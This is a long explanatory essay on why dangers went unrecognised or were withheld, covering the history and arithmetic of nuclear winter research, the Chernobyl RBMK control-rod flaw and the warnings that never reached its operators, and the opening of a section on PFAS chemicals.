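Optical depth measures how much a layer of smoke dims a beam of light. It equals the mass of smoke above each square meter of ground multiplied by the area that each gram blocks. If the optical depth is τ and the sun is overhead, the fraction of the direct beam that gets through is e^−τ, so each additional unit of optical depth cuts the beam to about 37 percent of what it was.

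Suppose that 225 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, which has an area of about 255 trillion square meters, and that each gram blocks 5 square meters:

- Smoke per square meter: 225 trillion grams ÷ 255 trillion m² ≈ 0.88 g/m²
- Optical depth: 0.88 × 5 ≈ 4.4
- Fraction of the direct beam that gets through: e^−4.4 ≈ 0.012, or about 1 percent

The mass comes from the main scenario in *Nuclear winter* (1983), a paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. The 5 square meters per gram is a round figure for absorption and scattering together. According to Levi and Rothman, absorption accounted for 2 square meters per gram in the 1983 calculation, and the optical depth from absorption alone was 1.6.

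The ground would get more than 1 percent of the usual light because some scattered light also reaches it from all over the sky. With absorption alone, about 20 percent of the light from an overhead sun would get through. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and the figure drops to about 4 percent. These estimates fit the 1983 paper's finding that average light levels could fall to a few percent of normal.

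Because the relationship is exponential, the amount of smoke makes a large difference. With a tenth as much smoke, 64 percent of the direct beam would get through. An early three-dimensional model at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, also found that a tenth of the smoke had very little effect on temperature.

### Dust and ozone, 1956 to 1975

Scientists had wondered about nuclear war and the climate long before 1982, but they mostly thought about dust. *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022), a history by the physicist Spencer Weart, mentions a 1956 study in which the US Weather Bureau considered it conceivable that dust from a war could start a new ice age. The Bureau did not publicize the study, and the military paid for other, secret studies. But in 1958 a leading climatologist wrote in an open review that the dust could alter the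 climate for a few years. Ralph Lapp and Barry Commoner, who had questioned the official line on fallout, were among those who issued warnings in the 1960s. By then the public had heard many predictions of the end of the world and took little notice.

Two longer studies followed. In 1965 Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organization, examined the environmental effects of nuclear war, including fires. The next year E. S. Batten of RAND assessed what dust might do to the weather. *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 National Academies report, found that both men lacked critical data and made assumptions that later looked wrong. Ayres thought very severe effects were possible but could not make a convincing case for them. Levi and Rothman noted that the studies of the mid-1960s loosely mentioned smoke as a threat to the climate,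 but nobody calculated its effect.

Research on supersonic airliners revealed the next danger. Atmospheric chemists had found that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball also makes nitrogen oxides, and a large one carries them into the stratosphere. H. M. Foley and M. A. Ruderman pointed this out in a journal in 1973, and in 1974 J. Hampson suggested that a full-scale war could remove nearly all of the ozone. Nitrogen oxides are catalysts, so the reaction does not use them up. Birks and Stephens (1986), in *Possible Toxic Environments Following a Nuclear War*, estimated that one molecule of nitric oxide can destroy a trillion or more molecules of ozone before it leaves the stratosphere.

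The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, reviewed these dangers in 1975. Its panel estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone in the northern hemisphere and 20 to 40 percent in the southern hemisphere. The panel thought the dust would probably cool the Earth no more than the 1883 eruption of Krakatau had, but stressed how little anyone knew. It did not calculate the effect of smoke. A few scientists objected at the time that the panel had dismissed possible calamities, and some specifically mentioned firestorms.

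Estimates of the ozone loss later fell because both superpowers had replaced many of their largest warheads with smaller ones whose clouds do not rise as high. In 1985 the Council's main scenario gave a maximum loss of 17 percent in the northern hemisphere. Adding a hundred 20-megaton bombs raised the maximum to 43 percent. Neither figure allowed for smoke. Birks and Stephens warned that hot smoke in the stratosphere would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone and slow its replacement.

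Current models include this heating and predict worse damage. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reported a study in which a fairly small war between India and Pakistan did as much damage to the ozone as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate the effect on people. The risk of sunburn rose significantly in the worst years, particularly for people with light skin. Smoke absorbs ultraviolet light, so survivors would face most of this danger after the sky began to clear.

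### Asteroids, smog and smoke

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sun. The next year William Moran of the National Research Council noticed that a large nuclear war might also raise a lot of dust. The Council set up a panel, which met in December 1981 and April 1982.

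Meanwhile, Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist working in Germany, and John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado, were studying the atmosphere after a nuclear war for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Crutzen had recently collected smoke from forest fires in Brazil. The two men suspected that a war would cause smog around the world. Smog needs sunlight to form, and Birks and Stephens recounted that Crutzen and Birks estimated the smoke because it might block that light. They found that fires across a million square kilometers of forest would darken much of the hemisphere, and they suggested that burning cities and oil stores might make even more smoke. Their article, published in June 1982, did not estimate how far the temperature would fall.

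Turco and his colleagues made that calculation. Pollack and Toon, who worked for NASA, had studied a dust storm that cooled Mars. Sagan (1983) wrote in his popular account *Nuclear Winter* that the group's calculations of the cooling from volcanic eruptions also agreed well with measurements. Turco worked for a private research company, R&D Associates, and had studied nuclear weapons effects for years. In April 1982 he presented the group's dust calculations to the Council's panel, and he and a colleague also reported Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke. The panel saw its importance at once. Turco and his co-authors added smoke to their model and began circulating the results in the spring of 1983. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter," according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

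Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it aimed at cities and industry. To estimate the smoke, they multiplied four numbers for each kind of fire, as Levi and Rothman set out:

| Fires | Area burned (km²) | Fuel burned (kg/m²) | Share becoming fine smoke | Share left after early rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
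| City centers | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Rest of cities | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

These add up to 210 million tonnes, and fires that kept smoldering supplied the rest of the 225 million. The model calculated that land temperatures would fall to between −15 and −25°C. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above a planet without oceans. Turco and his colleagues estimated that the oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of a continent and 70 percent near a coast. The smoke caused the deep cold, and the dust, which went higher, made it last longer.

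Levi and Rothman thought the area of city burned mattered more to the result than the area of forest. The 1983 figure for city area equaled the combined area of virtually every city in the developed world with more than 100,000 people, and they considered fires on that scale possible but very improbable. Warheads would also overlap, since as many as 60 might be aimed at Moscow alone. When they combined the plausible ranges for all the inputs, the total ranged from 4 to 318 million tonnes. By the arithmetic above, 4 million tonnes would block about 8 percent of the direct beam, and 318 million tonnes would block almost all of it.

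They especially criticized another scenario in the 1983 paper, in which only 100 megatons exploded over city centers and the cooling was as sharp as in the main one. People often cited it as proof that even a small war could cause nuclear winter. But Turco and his colleagues had changed several assumptions for this case, which raised the amount of smoke almost tenfold. Despite the low total yield, the bombs also had to burn the centers of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

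The Council's full report, which the Defense Department had requested, came out in 1985. Its main estimate was 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 million. Better models that included oceans and moving air generally predicted less cooling than the 1983 paper. In 1986 the climatologist Stephen Schneider and a co-author argued that the result would be closer to a "nuclear fall", though still ruinous. Turco, Toon and colleagues replied in *Climate and Smoke* in 1990 that the many corrections had largely canceled each other out, leaving the predicted effects little changed.

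### Livermore's study of August 1983

While the 1983 paper was still circulating as a draft, scientists at Livermore did their own study, which the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes in detail. They assumed a war in which about 6,300 warheads exploded with a total yield of 5,300 megatons, two-thirds of it from Soviet weapons. In this scenario, the fires burned 13 billion tonnes of fuel, nearly twice as much as the figures in the table imply.

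The Livermore team found that the smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90 percent or more. Average land temperatures there would fall by 5 to 10°C within five to ten days, and some places far from the sea could cool by as much as 30°C. Rainfall over the cooled land would drop by 20 to 30 percent. The team acknowledged weaknesses in its work, including its assumption that the atmosphere would go on clearing smoke at the normal rate. It called this assumption "clearly not valid" but had no computer model that could do better.

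The report was unclassified. According to the report, Crutzen and Birks's journal article had prompted the weapons laboratory to take up the question. The Energy Department released the report only decades later, after a freedom of information request, and at first withheld the team's names for privacy reasons. The delay kept very little from other scientists, because Michael MacCracken, a co-author, presented preliminary estimates at an international seminar in Sicily within ten days of the report's date.

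Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, had raised the wartime fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but he had never thought of smoke affecting the climate. The 1983 findings surprised him, and he looked for ways to refute or weaken them. With help from Livermore's staff, he published a critique in *Nature*, but conceded in it that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter. Other officials took the possibility seriously too. The National Security Archive has a chart from a February 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing that refers to "atmospheric trauma", and it reports that President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter made preventing nuclear war even more important, but was no reason to weaken deterrence.

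### Why nobody calculated it sooner

Nobody had enough bombs in 1945 to burn hundreds of cities. Levi and Rothman date the point at which a massive exchange became possible to the mid-1960s, so only about 17 years of the 37-year wait were a delay that someone might have avoided.

Much of the necessary information was public. Photographs of Hiroshima showed the fire damage. In 1950, Bethe compared a small atomic bomb with a hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American* and noted how far away the larger one would start fires. That December, a weather magazine reported that smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had spread across the continent and lowered the high temperature in Washington by several degrees. For the next 32 years, nobody, with or without a clearance, put the two facts together and worked out that smoke from fires started by nuclear weapons could cool the climate.

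Some of the science did not exist yet, either. Between 1975 and 1982, researchers learned a good deal about how soot absorbs light, and they needed computer models that could handle an atmosphere full of particles. Even after 1983, they had few measurements of smoke from large city fires. SCOPE, an international scientific study of the 1980s, noted that most of the data came from small samples burned in laboratories.

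In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, asked why American war planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire for more than half a century. She blamed the habits of military organizations. During the Second World War, the Air Force had believed in precision bombing of particular buildings, for which blast was the natural thing to measure. After the war it paid for more research on blast and became very good at predicting it. It never learned as much about fire, and experts outside the military reinforced the imbalance. Planners nearly added fire damage to their calculations in the early 1990s.

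Eden thought the error was large. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her claim that a nuclear firestorm would do damage two to five times farther out than the blast. If she was right, the planners had ordered far more warheads than their own goals required.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had studied nuclear targeting, wrote a hostile review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire* under the same title (Zimmerman 2005). He accused her of seeing a conspiracy where there was only ordinary government work, and argued that planners left fire out because nobody could predict it. He wrote that, by Eden's own account, reliable methods for calculating mass fires did not appear until the 1980s. He also objected to her opening example, a bomb that explodes on the ground at the Pentagon. A planner would normally choose an explosion in the air, which extends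 the blast, so her example made fire look more important by comparison.

Zimmerman was probably right that the planners lacked a method, but this does not answer Eden's main argument. Her publisher's summary describes organizations that concentrated on what they already did well, which requires no conspiracy. If nobody had paid for reliable fire calculations, the planners would be expected to lack them. The National Academies' account partly supports both Zimmerman and Eden. Strategists had argued into the early 1960s over whether to plan around blast or fire, and they chose blast because every explosion was certain to produce it. That was a sensible way to ensure a target was destroyed, but it gave them little reason to learn what the fires would do afterwards.

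Even a planner who counted fire damage would not necessarily have thought about the climate. The planners Eden describes wanted to know which buildings would be destroyed, and smoke drifting away from the target did not affect the answer. The people who did think about the climate came from atmospheric chemistry and planetary science. Publishing the secret studies of the 1950s might have drawn such scientists to the subject earlier, and access to the war plans would have helped them guess how many cities would burn, but they needed neither to get started. The delay was therefore mostly due to professional habit and missing science, and only in small part to secrecy.

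The first evidence dates from the mid-1960s at the latest, when Ayres considered fires. Crutzen and Birks, along with Turco's group, supplied the mechanism in 1982 and 1983, and the public heard about it almost immediately. The correct explanation is harder to date because scientists still disagree about how large the danger is.

### Los Alamos and the universities

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues began modeling a war between India and Pakistan. Using much better climate models than those of the 1980s, they found that even with far fewer explosions than the earlier studies had assumed, average land temperatures would fall by 1 to 2°C and stay lower for years. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory,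 traces the dispute that followed.

In 2014 a university group led by Michael Mills calculated that such a war would cool the Earth by about 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C after five years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model. They found only modest effects in the first few years, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues attribute the difference to how high the smoke rose. Mills's group had placed the smoke in the upper atmosphere, while Reisner's group simulated the fires and found that much less of it rose that high.

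The laboratories argue on technical grounds that researchers should calculate the fire rather than assume it. Several university studies had applied the area burned at Hiroshima, 13 square kilometers, to each explosion and estimated the fuel from the local population. Reisner's group instead surveyed the materials that could burn in particular places and used detailed models to simulate the fire and its smoke. The objection to the older method is reasonable, because a modern city contains different materials from the wooden Hiroshima of 1945, and collapsed concrete can smother a fire.

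Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the fire Los Alamos had modeled was not typical of the crowded cities of India and Pakistan, where there would be more fuel and firestorms would be more likely. If they are right, Los Alamos applied a more detailed method to an unsuitable case.

Benjamin Wagman then led a study at Livermore that used an approach similar to that of Los Alamos. In its simulations, smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in Reisner's, but the effects did not last as long as Mills had predicted. Wagman's team also tested how the height of the smoke depended on the amount of fuel. The result suggests that the predicted effects depend a good deal on assumptions about the city, and less on the kind of institution doing the modeling.

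### The 2025 report and its critics

Congress requested an independent assessment in a defense law for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee first had access to classified information to evaluate the government's modeling of the particles that explosions and fires would release. It then reviewed the open research on everything from the fires to the effects on society. Cleared experts had therefore examined at least some of the secret work, as an outside panel might have done for Longmire's EMP recordings, but readers without a clearance still cannot check the classified material.

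The committee offered four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and criticized earlier work for assuming wars much larger than today's arsenals would allow. It did no modeling and did not say which side was right. It judged that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about fires and the smoke they produce. Its main recommendation was that government agencies support a series of comparisons between models run on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

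In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Andrew Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, considered the report careful but thought it avoided the politics. He accused scientists at the weapons laboratories of not collaborating with their civilian colleagues, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and published papers. He wrote that the laboratories have far more money and computing power and could use them to design studies whose assumptions both sides accept. He believes the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back.

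As evidence, Ross quoted remarks that Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, made to the committee in September 2023. Dubey was asked how smoke particles settle out of the air, and went on to talk about national security. He said scientists should be evenhanded, and suggested that other countries were less open-minded and less guided by science than the United States. Ross answered that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for a new United Nations study of the subject, while the United States abstained.

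Dubey's comments show that at least one laboratory scientist was thinking about national security, but they cannot show that Reisner's fire model was wrong. Civilian scientists have political aims too. According to the American Institute of Physics, Turco's group announced its results in 1983 with the open aim of promoting arms control. Livermore's two studies are also evidence against the idea that weapons laboratories always minimize the danger, since the first roughly agreed with Turco's group and the second found more cooling than Los Alamos had. The two communities have also worked together. Toon co-authored the 1980s Los Alamos simulation in which sunlight lifted the smoke into the stratosphere.

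Ross's complaint about collaboration is more persuasive than his account of motives. If each group learns the other's assumptions only when a paper appears, a disagreement about fuel or wind can last for years when a joint study might settle it in months. Both groups do publish, so this differs from the secrecy that hid the Yucca recording.

### What remains uncertain about the cooling

Researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth substantially. A 2007 study of a large nuclear war by Robock and two colleagues predicted cooling of 7 to 8°C for several years, and still 4°C after a decade. Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. That depends on which targets the combatants choose, how much of each city burns, whether firestorms form and how much smoke the rain removes in the first hours, and errors accumulate from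 one step to the next.

Most studies have counted only the black carbon in the smoke, assuming that sunlight would destroy the other carbon compounds in the stratosphere. Those compounds change how much light the smoke absorbs, how high it rises and how long it stays up. The National Academies committee asked for measurements of real fires in cities and suburbs, because existing figures for their emissions are highly uncertain. It also noted that predictions for the oceans rely on a single model.

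In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an October lecture announcement, Toon writes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. He thinks environmental change and the collapse of farming could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but that these deaths are much harder to predict. The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel to examine the question, its first such study since 1988, and the panel's report is due in 2027. Scientists and policy specialists met in Stockholm in June 2026 to discuss the effects of nuclear war and how governments should deal with the risk. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects their papers.

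## The reactor flaw that Chernobyl's operators were not told about

Nobody had calculated how smoke would affect the climate, so American war planners had nothing to reveal. But the engineers behind the RBMK, a Soviet power reactor, knew from measurements by early 1984 that the rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly speed it up. They wrote to the directors of several power stations, but nobody changed the operating instructions. On April 26, 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within ten seconds the reactor was bursting.

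*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a panel of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the fullest account of who knew what. Engineers usually call it INSAG-7, after the panel's initials. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, who had gone through the designers' papers on behalf of the country's nuclear safety regulator.

### How steam and shutdown rods could raise the power

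A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The neutrons are more likely to do this after a material called a moderator has slowed them down. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in normally weakens the reaction.

In the RBMK, the moderator is a stack of graphite seven meters high and almost twelve across. About 1,660 tubes run through it, holding the fuel and the water that cools it. The water boils on its way up, and the steam drives the turbines. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, while the graphite goes on slowing them, so the reaction speeds up and makes still more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, so this is known as a positive void effect. In most Western power reactors the water is the moderator, so the reaction weakens when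 the water boils away.

Less than 1 percent of the neutrons in a reactor, a share physicists call β, come out seconds later than the rest. A disturbance smaller than β raises the power slowly enough for people and machines to correct it, while a larger one can multiply the power in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that if the reactor lost its water, the disturbance would peak at 2β and then reverse, shutting the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onward found that the disturbance would reach 5β and would not reverse.

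A new RBMK did not have this problem, because it started with about 240 extra absorbers among its fuel. The stations removed them as the fuel aged, to get more energy from it, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one left.

The rods had a separate fault. Most of them had a length of graphite, called the displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. It kept water from filling the channel when an operator pulled the rod out. The displacer was shorter than the core, so with the rod fully out, there were 1.25 meters of water above the displacer and 1.25 meters below it. As the rod began its 18-second insertion, the displacer pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger while the absorber was still entering at the top.

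One rod had little effect. The danger arose when operators had pulled nearly all the rods fully out and the reaction was strong near the bottom of the core. The operators had a rough guide to this in the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the absorbing power of the rods in the core as a number of standard rods. Research after the accident showed how much depended on it:

| Margin | Rule at Chernobyl in 1986 | Effect of pressing the shutdown button |
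|---|---|---|
| 30 rods | Normal at full power (26 to 30) | Strong braking |
| 15 rods | Shut down at once | Less than 1β of braking in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Forbidden | A push upward for the first eight seconds |

The rule therefore required operators to shut down the reactor when the shutdown system was barely working. An operator who found that the margin had dropped to 7 and obeyed the rule would have made things worse.

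### Leningrad, Ignalina and a letter

The ministry responsible for the RBMK's design also made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, while a different ministry ran Chernobyl. NIKIET, a design institute in Moscow, was the reactor's chief designer, and the Kurchatov Institute supplied the physics.

From 1973, engineers at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, measured the void effect and saw it grow to about 5β as the fuel aged and the extra absorbers came out. On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel in that reactor failed and radioactive material escaped. The operators had been running with a margin well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel, but according to Shteynberg's commission, the specialists the ministry appointed afterwards understood that the design was at fault. Nobody told the managers of the other RBMK stations the real cause. The Kurchatov Institute called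 for an additional, faster shutdown system, but the designers did not install one until after Chernobyl.

Engineers found the fault in the rods in late 1983, while testing them during the start-up of a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. They found the same effect during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might speed up the reaction. It added that more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". The institute wanted the rods redesigned and, until then, a limit on how many rods operators could pull out completely.

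NIKIET wrote to the stations on February 2, 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, has a volunteer's translation of the letter. The website credits the warning to Ignalina's operators, but the translator identifies the sender as NIKIET, where the signer, Y. M. Cherkashov, worked. The letter refers to the institutes by post-office-box numbers, as Soviet officials often did to hide nuclear and military organizations. But the mailing list names the directors of four stations, including Viktor Brukhanov at Chernobyl.

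The letter would not have alarmed Brukhanov. The largest effect it reported was 0.03β, when 24 emergency rods moved together. Cherkashov explained the mechanism correctly, but wrote that nobody had seen the effect when all the rods dropped at once, because some were always partway in. He called the effect "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had been made. He proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a meter inside the core. He also listed several ways to redesign the rods or the core.

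Nobody added the limit to the operating instructions, and the designers did not change the rods. They had found the fault but did not realize how bad it could get. Even the limit might not have been enough, since Shteynberg's commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of 3 to 5 rods.

### What the operators had to go on

As at Oak Ridge, Chernobyl's workers were given a rule without being told the reason for it. Their instructions required a margin of at least 15 rods, but described it as a way to keep the power even across the core and did not mention that it also affected whether the emergency system would work.

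The operators also had no gauge showing the margin. A computer some 50 meters from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and no alarm sounded when it fell too low. The reactor was least stable at low power, but the instructions set no minimum power for steady running. They also did not limit how many rods an operator could fully withdraw.

### The night of April 26

The station was testing whether a turbine cut off from its steam would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps in an emergency. The plan called for 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. On the afternoon of April 25, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked for a postponement, and the reactor ran at half power for hours. Meanwhile xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Soon after midnight the power fell to 30 megawatts or less, for reasons Shteynberg's commission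 could not establish. The operators pulled out more rods to overcome the xenon but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts. They ran the test anyway. Engineers later calculated from the station's tapes that the margin was then about 8 rods, a figure the operators did not have.

The operators cut the steam to the turbine at 1:23:04. Four of the eight pumps began to slow, and for about half a minute the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button, and the commission could not discover why. Three seconds later, alarms signaled that the power was rising too fast. The water had been close to boiling, so the additional heat quickly turned it to steam, and the void effect drove the power higher. The power may have reached 100 times the reactor's rated capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, an industry reference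 page. By 1:23:49 at least one fuel channel had burst. The control rods stuck about halfway down.

The rods probably set this off. In 1990 NIKIET calculated that their effect alone was too small to destroy the fuel, and suggested that something else, such as a disturbance in the pumps, had contributed. Shteynberg's commission rejected this because a slight change in the assumed starting conditions could turn minor damage into a catastrophe. NIKIET was also judging its own design. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but thought the question mattered little because a flaw that could have caused the accident should not have been there.

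The operators made serious mistakes. They changed the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power, instead of stopping to think. The previous morning, they had kept the reactor running for hours with a margin below 15, though they had reason to distrust the computer's figure. They left the emergency cooling system disconnected for about eleven hours, which did not affect the accident but showed how lightly they took such precautions. The IAEA's advisers called some of their actions "most ill judged" and noted that with almost every rod fully out, even well-designed rods would have been slow to stop the reactor.

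But the reactor could have reached a similar state without any mistake. If it had been at full power with a margin of 26 rods, and an equipment failure had triggered an automatic cut in power, the margin could have fallen below 15 in about an hour. Shteynberg's commission concluded that shutting the reactor down then might have had the same result.

### From Vienna to INSAG-7

Some Soviet experts blamed the design almost immediately. On May 1, 1986, V. P. Volkov, who led research on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the rods and the void effect had caused the accident. He wrote to the country's leaders eight days later. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of the council that reviewed the causes, even though his institute had supplied the reactor's physics. The council blamed the accident entirely on the operators.

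The Politburo discussed the accident on July 3, 1986. Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's investigation, reported "serious flaws in the design of the reactor" but considered the operators' mistakes more important (transcript in the National Security Archive, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986*). He also said that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*).

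Foreign experts heard a milder version at a meeting in Vienna that August. The written report for the meeting, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), attributed the accident to "a combination of several unlikely events". It admitted that an RBMK could have a positive void effect and that the rods were fairly slow, but claimed that their large number made up for their slowness. The Soviet delegation did not mention that the rods could raise the power. The delegation's leader, Valery Legasov, argued that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

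The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and largely accepted it in INSAG-1, the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which they prepared with the Soviet experts.

But the Soviet delegation had brought useful data on where the rods were and how power was distributed in the core. When Western analysts tried to reproduce the accident from these data, some found that the void effect alone could not explain such a fast surge, and they proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts confirmed the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in the autumn of 1987.

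INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the way the Soviet Union regulated its reactors, and withdrew some of the charges against the operators. In 1986, Soviet experts had told the IAEA's advisers that the rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The operators had also blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, but the procedures required this at such low power. The advisers wrote that their first report would have been different if they had known about the rods.

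Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, thought that they still had not gone far enough. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed the idea that running too many pumps had made the water boil at the bottom of the core and destabilized the reactor. He had strong reason to defend himself, since a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served about three. But Shteynberg's commission partly supported him, finding that the additional pumps had, if anything, held the surge back.

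### Why the warning did not reach the control room

Secrecy best explains why Chernobyl's staff were not told what caused the 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant. Officials gave a misleading cause, so the staff could not know that a reactor like theirs had become dangerous while running with a low reactivity margin. An honest report would have given them a reason to take the margin seriously ten years before their own accident.

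Secrecy explains less about the rods, because NIKIET sent its letter to Chernobyl's director and engineers had measured the effect on his own reactor. The IAEA's advisers found that people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Cherkashov's letter supports this, since he treated the effect as a curiosity that other rods would always cancel out. The designers also lacked the means to check, because computer models that could simulate the reaction throughout the core in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident. The Kurchatov Institute has less of an excuse, since its letter of December 1983 described how the danger could develop from an ordinary drop in power.

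The designers' interests made it easier for them to believe that nothing was wrong. They had avoided abrupt shutdowns because the power grid depended on these reactors, and in 1990 RBMKs still produced almost half of the country's nuclear electricity. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry in charge of the design, so nobody independent could insist on a change. After the accident, the people who had approved the reactor had a more obvious motive to keep quiet about the rods.

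The first evidence of the rod flaw dates from late 1983. The designers explained the mechanism within about three months, but nobody correctly judged how large the effect was until after the explosion. The flaw was publicly recognized in 1987. The Western analysts identified the effect after about a year with the Vienna data, so outside reviewers with the drawings might well have found it in the 1970s. By 1984, though, the designers already knew about it, and reviewers would have helped mainly by asking what happened when nearly all the rods were out.

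### The repairs

Less than six weeks after the accident, Soviet officials announced the main changes to the remaining RBMKs. The stations were to adjust the rods' upper stops so that the rods always stayed 1.2 meters inside the core, add 30 fixed absorbers to each reactor (later about 80), and double the minimum margin to 30 rods. None of these changes required new technology. Shteynberg's commission took how quickly they were announced as a sign that the designers had understood the problems all along. That inference is fair for the rods, because engineers had proposed similar measures in 1983 and 1984.

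Larger changes took longer. Engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no water at the bottom of the channel, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also developed a separate set of 24 fast rods that could enter the core in 2.5 seconds. They tested this system in 1987 and 1988 and had installed it in every operating RBMK by 1991. The additional absorbers and the higher margin reduced the void effect from about 5β to about 1β. Kubarev (1993) published measurements from the modified reactors in *Nuclear Technology*, an American journal.

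## PFAS: a danger held inside companies

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water, oil and stains. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, treated fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. By the late 1970s the two main American producers, 3M and DuPont, knew that some of these chemicals were building up in their workers' blood and could injure laboratory animals. Few people outside the industry heard of the danger before 2000. 3M and DuPont mostly just did not publish what they knew, whereas the Soviet officials who hid the cause of the Leningrad accident were backed by a state secrecy system.

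### Why PFAS spread

All PFAS contain carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* describes this bond as one of the strongest in organic chemistry, and sunlight, bacteria and digestion hardly affect it. Unlike radioactive iodine, which soon decays, PFAS accumulate for as long as anyone releases them, and rivers, winds and ocean currents can carry them for decades. Chemists have found one PFAS in penguins and elephant seals in the Southern Ocean.

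The two most important compounds here are PFOS and PFOA, which each have a chain of eight carbon atoms. 3M's stain repellent Scotchgard was a source of PFOS. DuPont bought PFOA from 3M, called it C8, and used it to make Teflon. People excrete both compounds slowly. In 1994 DuPont estimated that half of the PFOA in a person's blood would leave in 1.5 to 3 years. If the half-life is two years, a person who absorbs the same small amount every day will build up more than 1,000 days' worth before the level stops rising (about 1.44 times the half-life in days).

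### Guy and Taves call 3M

In 1975 Warren Guy of the University of Florida and Donald Taves of the University of Rochester were investigating an unexpected form of fluorine in human blood. It was attached to carbon, unlike the inorganic fluoride in drinking water. Blood samples from five places in New York and Texas had about the same level of it, although some of the places had much more natural fluoride in their water than others.

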